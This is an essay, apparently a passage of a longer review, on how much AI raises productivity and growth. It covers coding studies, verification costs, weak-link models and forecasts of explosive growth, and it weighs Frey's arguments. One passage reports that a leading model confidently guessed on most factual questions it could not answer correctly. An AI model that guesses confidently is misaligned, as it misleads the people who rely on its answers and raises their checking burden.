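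People's own estimates of how much AI helps them can be unreliable. Developers in the first trial overestimated the benefit by 40 percentage points on average. In a later METR survey of 349 technical workers (2026), the median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the wording. Speed may rise more than value when, for example, a researcher uses AI to build a data dashboard in an hour instead of a week, but the project hardly needed one. The same problem affects METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026), which estimates that seven staff members worked 1.5 to 13 times faster on tasks they did with Claude Code. METR treats those figures as a rough upper limit on the real gain.

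### What happens after the code is written

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose technology chief ordered in June 2025 that output be doubled. The company measured progress toward this target by counting pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program that colleagues review before accepting. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests over 28 months.

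The company reached that level in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. After removing the effect of changes that applied to everyone at the company, He and colleagues estimated the gain from AI itself at about 1.5 times. The typical pull request also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces.

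Reviewers could not keep up, as Frey would predict. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. But the company then did something his argument does not allow for, and handed much of the checking to machines:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with written comments | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

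Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. If careful human checking were as necessary as Frey believes, such a large cut in it should have done some visible damage. Damage may still appear, because reversals reveal quick, obvious failures but not code that becomes hard to maintain years later. He and colleagues regard the company as close to a best case because it set no limit on spending for AI tools and much of its code was new. The gain was 44 per cent in newer parts of the code and a statistically uncertain 12 per cent in older ones, which may help explain why METR's developers struggled in mature projects.

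A pull request is still not a product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who took up AI with a similarly active one from a year earlier, then measured every stage from typing code to releasing software. For someone who had adopted every kind of tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, the increases were:

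| Stage | Compared with before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

So a 180 per cent rise in commits became a 30 per cent rise in releases. Demirer and colleagues explain this with weak links, steps that stay slow and limit the whole process. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that follows. Elasticity measures how easily one input can stand in for another, and 0.25 is low. With one stage and equal weights, such a process looks like this:

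output = (½ × code⁻³ + ½ × human effort⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, output is 1. Doubling the code raises output to 1.21. An infinite amount of code would raise it only to 1.26, because the rest of the work still requires human effort.

This is the best evidence for Frey's conclusion, though it supports his mechanism less well. Besides checking code, developers test and polish software and work out what users want before releasing it, and a perfectly reliable model would not remove all of that work. Demand was another limit. New apps became more common in three of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues studied, including Apple's and Google's, yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of them. Either many of the extra apps were poor, or people take time to find good ones. The study leaves out software that companies write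 for themselves, so it would miss any gains there.

Some of these limits may be temporary. Demirer told Eastwood, in *AI boosts worker productivity*, that part of the bottleneck is mechanical tasks that AI is not yet good at. He advises companies to use smaller teams and move people towards the end of the process, where work now piles up.

### Does checking have to stay slow?

Frey illustrates the problem with the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, which filed an emergency motion in a Manhattan bankruptcy court without catching its made-up citations. The opposing lawyers found them. The example is vivid but awkward for his argument, because a database search can show in seconds that a case does not exist. Checking whether a real case supports the lawyer's point is much harder to automate.

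Mathematics has gone furthest in reducing the effort of checking work. A program such as Lean can confirm every step of a proof written in its formal language, however strange the idea behind it, so a person only has to check that the formal statement matches the intended question. Automated tests do something similar for software, but they catch only failures somebody thought to test for. No equivalent exists for checking a merger strategy or a diagnosis in an unusual patient.

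Wu (2026), in *Execution is becoming cheap, trust is not*, distinguishes tasks with measurable results and a feedback loop, which she expects machines to take over, from tasks without them. AI may also improve faster on measurable tasks, because developers can train models on answers that a computer can check. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* warns that the recent acceleration may not extend to work that is hard to verify. The verification tax could therefore fall quickly in programming and mathematics but hardly change in management or law.

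Models could also lower the tax by flagging doubtful answers instead of guessing, because a checker could then concentrate on those answers. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) that GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59 per cent of the factual questions it could not answer correctly. In October, the firm reported a rate of 4 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*. Confident guessing is still common among leading models, but the wide gap between these rates suggests that developers can reduce it.

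### Audit trails, liability and junior staff

Frey wants institutions that make checking easier. Companies would record where each claim came from and what an AI agent did, so that reviewers don't have to reconstruct everything, and professions would agree on how much checking counts as due diligence. He expects regulators, insurers and courts to take far longer over this than AI companies take to release a new model.

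Clear liability rules would help firms decide how much checking is worth paying for. Suppose an hour of review costs 100 dollars and lowers the chance of a serious error by one percentage point. The review is worth paying for if the error would cost the firm more than 10,000 dollars, but the firm can't work out that cost without knowing who would be liable for the loss. The stakes are higher with agents that move money or delete databases on their own, because a mistake may do damage before anyone reads the output.

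Some rules of this kind would not raise productivity. Frey cites a federal judge in Texas who requires lawyers to certify that they have verified any AI-drafted language by traditional legal research. The requirement protects the court, but it does not reduce the time lawyers spend checking AI output. Audit trails are more promising because they could make the same check faster.

Frey also warns that companies that let AI write first drafts will hire and train fewer juniors, and later run short of people who can spot errors. Each firm has a reason to let others do the training, so the shortage could develop even if every manager foresaw it. Catalini shares the worry but, according to MIT Sloan, also thinks AI can train experts faster than before. The customer-service study somewhat supports this view, since novices gained most from a tool that passed on good practice. It does not show that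 they learned to catch the tool's mistakes.

### How long reorganisation takes

Aghion and Bunel put electricity's delay at about thirty years, compared with Frey's estimate of about forty, and attribute it to factory layout. Mills built for water power drove all their machines from one long rotating shaft. Steam engines and the first electric motors turned the same kind of shaft, so owners still had to place similar machines side by side. In the 1910s, small motors allowed each machine to run separately, so owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, which led to the assembly line.

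If AI takes thirty years to raise productivity, the date of the gains depends on when the count starts. Aghion and Bunel count from the rise of machine learning in the 1990s and conclude that the gains are due in the next few years. Counting from the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 would put them in the 2050s. Frey also told the World Economic Forum that the benefits of the factory system took around seven decades to reach most people in Britain. That figure describes how long workers waited for a share of the gains, which depended partly on who could vote, not how long factories took to raise output.

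The coding studies give more direct evidence of how fast AI diffuses. At the company He and colleagues examined, developers' output rose about 12 per cent when they started using AI and had roughly doubled after nine months. This looks like people learning new habits, which would make diffusion slow, but better models came out in the same months, and He and colleagues could not separate the two effects. Demirer and colleagues looked only at developers who had adopted Claude Code within three weeks of its release. The effect on their commits declined, levelled off, and then rose sharply when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. If better models cause most of the improvement, a firm can get it almost immediately, without reorganising. Frey's long delays would then apply mainly to later stages, such as review and release, where firms do have to reorganise.

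### Poorer countries

Frey is more hopeful about developing countries than about rich ones. He told the World Economic Forum that an accountant in New York earns roughly ten times as much as one in Manila, and he expects AI to narrow the difference in what they can produce. He compares this to satellite navigation, which let anyone with a driving licence compete with taxi drivers who had memorised the streets. Unlike taxi driving, accounting can also be done from another country, and machine translation makes this possible for countries where few people speak English. Car manufacturing spread from Detroit to other Western cities and then to places with lower wages, such as China, and Frey thinks services could follow a similar path.

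He does not consider this catch-up automatic, and his verification tax may be one obstacle. If a client needs an expert to answer for the accounts, someone the client trusts, perhaps in New York, must still sign off on a cheaper draft from Manila. The argument is strongest for standardised services such as customer support, where novices have gained most and mistakes are easy to see. But AI may soon perform these services without an accountant or agent in either city, which would give the New York firm less reason to send the work abroad.

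## Forecasts of explosive growth and Frey's case against them

Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add less than one percentage point a year to growth, as do Aghion and Bunel. Many people who build AI expect more than ten times that. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, says AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has written that the coming decade could bring 30 per cent a year or more. Economists call growth at that pace explosive, since it would double an economy in under three years. Moll and Imas (2026) quote both forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, along with an Anthropic researcher's advice to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s, which they read as growth of 100 per cent a year.

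Anthropic's own economists are more guarded. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (2026), Korinek, Jones and colleagues model three paths to 2030 without assigning them probabilities. In their model, the US economy grows by 2 per cent a year without AI. The table combines the paper's GDP levels with growth rates from Cambridge economist Diane Coyle's *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (2026) and task shares and unemployment rates from Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

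| Scenario | Share of tasks AI performs | GDP in 2030, compared with no AI | Annual GDP growth | Unemployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest | 4% | 1.6% higher | 2.4% | hardly changed |
| Substantial | 12% | 8.3% higher | 5.4% | 4.6% |
| Extreme | nearly a third | 32% higher | 15.4% | nearly 12% |

Only the extreme scenario reaches double-digit growth, with a rate of 15.4 per cent by 2030 as AI rapidly takes over office, sales, professional and management work. This growth does not depend on robots, because AI does no physical work in the model. The model ends in 2030, so it gives no evidence on whether growth would stay that high.

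### How growth could explode

Standard growth theory allows all of this. Extra machines normally help less and less, because there are only so many people to run them. A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from its fifth oven and almost nothing from its fiftieth. If the ovens could run themselves, the fiftieth would add as much bread as the fifth. An economy of such machines could keep growing just by reinvesting what it produces:

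growth = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation = 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.05 = 10 per cent

In this example, people save 30 per cent of output. Each year, every dollar of capital produces 50 cents of output, and 5 per cent of the capital wears out.

AI that also did research would add a second feedback loop. Its discoveries would raise output per dollar of capital, and the richer economy could pay for more AI research, so the growth rate would keep rising. Growth would rise to 13 per cent if output per dollar of capital reached 60 cents, and to 30 per cent if it reached 1.17 dollars. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, note that growth can explode this way in earlier models if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas.

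In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) identify three ways AI could accelerate growth. First, investors can expand an AI workforce like any other kind of capital, so more output can pay for more AI workers, who also produce more ideas. Second, that workforce could grow very fast. Third, rapid automation would make output jump while it is under way, even if the jump is temporary. They examine nine counterarguments, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out growth about ten times faster than today's.

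The 10 per cent growth in the example depends heavily on its inputs. Korinek and colleagues put the US capital stock at 3.5 times annual output, which means a dollar of capital produces about 29 cents a year. At that ratio, the same saving rate gives growth of only 3.6 per cent. To reach 10 per cent, AI would have to make capital about 1.75 times as productive, or people would have to save more than half of what they earn. *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a blog series, calculates from US supply-chain data that a fully automated economy could double in about a year. That is a maximum growth rate, since it assumes the economy concentrates on the industries machines need to reproduce themselves, leaving much less for what households want.

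The Foundation for American Innovation's *the limits to explosive growth* makes a more theoretical objection. It calls these results knife-edge, because growth eventually falls back to normal if the returns to capital diminish even slightly. But that can take a long time. If doubling the capital stock raised output by 93 per cent instead of 100, for example, capital's growth rate would have fallen only from 10 to about 8.4 per cent by the time the stock had grown tenfold. For the next decade or two, whether machines can take over nearly all the work matters far more than whether returns diminish slightly.

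### Frey on the "last invention"

In the mid-1960s the mathematician I. J. Good argued that an "ultraintelligent machine" could design better machines, which would make it "the last invention that man need ever make". Frey replied in March 2026 with *Will artificial general intelligence really be the 'last invention'?*, an essay that Arab News carried. He grants for the sake of argument that AI can learn, experiment and find new solutions. AI's mathematical discoveries of 2026 therefore don't refute this essay, though they do count against his earlier claims about insight.

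Frey compares discovery to a chain that is only as strong as its weakest link. The space shuttle Challenger had world-class engines, but it broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986 because a small rubber seal called an O-ring failed in the cold. Similarly, artificial general intelligence (AGI) might greatly speed up early medical research, but patients gain nothing until somebody completes the trials, makes the drug at scale and wins approval. Frey expects people to move to whichever stages remain slow.

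Frey defines AGI as AI that can perform any cognitive task, which causes a problem for his argument because designing a trial, writing an application to a regulator and scheduling a factory are all cognitive tasks. Robots might do much of the physical work. That leaves fewer weak links than Frey lists, mainly official permission and the time it takes to see what happens to patients or materials. AI cannot complete a five-year follow-up in a week, though it could choose better drugs to test and help to run more trials at once.

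A slow stage also doesn't have to stop research. A laboratory that used to produce 10 hypotheses a month and test 8 might, with AI, produce 20 and test 12. Its backlog of untested hypotheses would grow four times as fast, but it would also get 50 per cent more results.

Korinek and colleagues' model does support Frey. Even in their extreme scenario, where a richer economy spends about a third more on research, the stock of ideas in 2030 is only 0.6 per cent larger than it would be without AI. Physical tasks still hold research back, and new ideas take decades to accumulate. They think the estimate is probably a lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation could speed each other up.

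Frey next argues that AGI would have to outperform people who use AGI, not just people working without it. He expects humans and machines together to beat either alone, because they have different blind spots. He cites an amateur who defeated top Go programs, although an AI had found the winning method first.

A human and an AI with different blind spots do not necessarily make better decisions together than the AI does alone. Suppose an AI gets 990 out of 1,000 decisions right. A human reviewer corrects five of the ten mistakes but also overturns one in every hundred correct decisions. Together they get about 985 right, which is worse than the AI alone. Explosive growth also requires that output can grow without more people, which is possible even if people remain useful. A reviewer who improves the work does not prevent such growth if the work could continue without them.

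Finally, Frey argues that much of the knowledge behind an invention is local and unwritten. Delegations from Italy, Germany and the Soviet Union travelled to see Henry Ford's factories because the routines and daily problem-solving on the shop floor were not written down in any blueprint. Toyota's production system was hard to copy for the same reason. Frey doubts that companies could capture this knowledge by putting cameras and microphones everywhere, because workers may not share what they know when they are being watched, and European privacy and AI laws would get in the way.

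But an AI that learned on the job might not need anyone to explain the work. It could pick up a factory's routines by taking part in them, as an apprentice does, and its owner could then copy it to a thousand other factories. European law would not stop this from happening outside Europe. Carmaking eventually spread from Detroit around the world, so the need for unwritten knowledge seems more likely to delay a technology's spread than to prevent it.

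Frey's essay contains no growth rate. Readers would need numbers for the steps in his chain to judge how much the slow ones matter, because a delay of five years would have very different consequences from one of 50.

### The arithmetic of weak links

In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), the Stanford economist Charles Jones observes that Americans have about 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as in the 1970s but are not 100 million times as productive. Computers calculate very quickly, but people still have to decide which calculations are worth doing. US growth has stayed at roughly 2 per cent a year for 150 years, even as electricity, antibiotics and the internet arrived.

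The effect of a weak link depends on the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Korinek and colleagues set at 0.5. At that value, if a share *s* of all tasks, measured by spending, becomes free and unlimited while the output of the other tasks stays the same, then:

output = 1 ÷ (1 − *s*)

Software accounts for about 2 per cent of the US economy, so free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 2 per cent. Larger shares have much larger effects:

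| Share of tasks made free | Output, compared with before | Growth per year if this takes 15 years | Growth per year if this takes 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 4.7% | 2.3% |
| 90% | 10 times | 16.6% | 8.0% |
| 99% | 100 times | 35.9% | 16.6% |

Two people can therefore accept the same theory but disagree about whether growth will be fast or extraordinary, because one expects AI to take over half of all tasks by the early 2040s and the other expects 90 per cent. Most of the gain comes from automating the last few tasks, which Frey thinks will take longest to automate.

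The elasticity also matters a great deal. In one of the illustrations in Jones's essay, replacing half of all economic inputs would raise GDP by 19 per cent, according to the blog Conversable Economist, whose author is managing editor of the journal that published the essay. That fits an elasticity of about 0.2, at which even making 90 per cent of tasks free would not quite double output. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates range from below one to above one. Above one, there would be no weak links, because plenty of one thing could make up for a shortage of another.

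The formula also ignores what happens to the workers whose tasks are automated. If half of all tasks no longer needed anyone, and everyone could do the remaining work equally well, the output of that work could double as well. Total output would then quadruple, growing by 9.7 per cent a year over 15 years. The real gain would be smaller and slower because a software engineer cannot easily become an electrician. But retraining could matter almost as much to growth as the technology.

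Jones and Tonetti include weak links in a full model of the economy. They estimate that if businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87 per cent of TFP growth up to 2023 would not have happened. They asked ChatGPT which tasks businesses had automated, a step they call "heroic". If AI continues the historical pattern of the private economy, they find that growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as fast as the computer industry has, incomes in the model become infinite around 2060. This is impossible in a real economy, but it shows how sharply growth in the model accelerates once the last weak links are automated.

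Bayesian Investor's critique, *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), reports that growth in the faster case reaches 13 per cent by 2040, but Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 per cent by then. Weak links therefore rule out Amodei's forecast only if automation in most industries stays slower than it has been in computing.

### Do the models underestimate AI?

Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, argues that Jones and Tonetti's model contains little that is specific to AI. He was responding to an earlier version, in which output was just 4 per cent higher by 2040. In the model, new ideas improve all tasks in a general way. His best point is that real companies would have a strong financial incentive to improve whichever task was holding up the others, so a bottleneck may not last long. This argument works for warehouse robots but less well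 for land, or for the years a medical trial needs.

Coey also objects that the model cannot represent AI improving itself, because it does not separate ideas about AI from other ideas. He doubts that estimates from the past 40 years still apply if AI helps scientists combine earlier work and search more efficiently. The computer-industry case partly addresses this doubt because it assumes a break with the general pattern, but the speed it assumes is still based on the past.

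The model already allows capital to replace people completely at any task, so the "digital workers" Coey proposes adding would raise growth only if they became good at the bottleneck tasks, or if companies could multiply them much faster than other machines. His last suggestion is that AI might make people faster at the bottleneck tasks, as it does when it helps a scientist plan an experiment. This could help growth without full automation. Coey concedes that he has not built a model with any of these features.

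### What people will want to buy

Coyle approaches the question from the demand side, asking what AI's extra production would be for, while most studies estimate how large it could be. In the mid-nineteenth century, people had to work about three hours to buy an hour of good reading light. By the late twentieth, they had to work less than half a second. Electricity changed almost everything, yet generating it now makes up only about 2 per cent of British GDP, and printing only 0.5 per cent. When a technology succeeds, its products become so cheap that people spend most of their money on other things. Coyle expects the same to happen to AI, with growth coming from problems that people still want to solve.

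This is close to Frey's claim that lasting growth needs new products. Both explain why growth fades after a technology has become cheap, but neither rules out very fast growth while its price is falling.

Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, adds that spending will shift towards goods and services that people value because a human provides them. If audiences want to hear a human pianist, a robot that plays every note perfectly cannot replace one. Frey does not use this argument in his essay, although it would support his case better than tacit knowledge does, because better robots could learn a factory's routines but could not be the human a customer is paying for.

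### Moll and Imas

Moll and Imas show how little an economist needs to doubt AI in order to doubt explosive growth. They think the explosion in capabilities that technologists predicted is already happening. Even so, they consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline, though they stop short of calling it a forecast. In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

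1. Automation spreads quickly through the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that machines produce.
3. Somebody can afford the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain.
5. AI automates research and makes technology advance explosively.

A short burst of explosive growth does not require every condition on the list. In the extreme scenario from Korinek and colleagues, growth reaches 15 per cent even though AI automates no physical work and barely speeds up the growth of ideas. The scenario therefore meets only part of the first condition and does not meet the fifth. The conditions make more sense as requirements for sustained double-digit growth.

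Moll has also bet on his view. Under the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), he will direct 40,000 dollars to a charity if US real GDP per person rises at least 15 per cent above its previous peak within a year, at any point up to the end of 2033. Otherwise, the philosopher William MacAskill will pay him 10,000 dollars. At those odds, the bet favours Moll if the chance of such growth is below 20 per cent. The bet would not settle the whole dispute, because Moll would still win if growth were 12 per cent for several years, which would contradict his essay with Imas.

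Frey's view of growth differs greatly from that of Moll and Imas. At 4.5 per cent a year, the US economy would nearly double in 15 years and end up about 44 per cent bigger than if it grew at its usual 2 per cent. Korinek and colleagues expect the workforce to grow by about 0.3 per cent a year, so output per worker would have to rise by around 4 per cent a year. That is faster than output per hour rose in the computer boom of 1996 to 2004, and the growth would have to last longer. Frey thinks the world would be fortunate if AI matched that boom even briefly.
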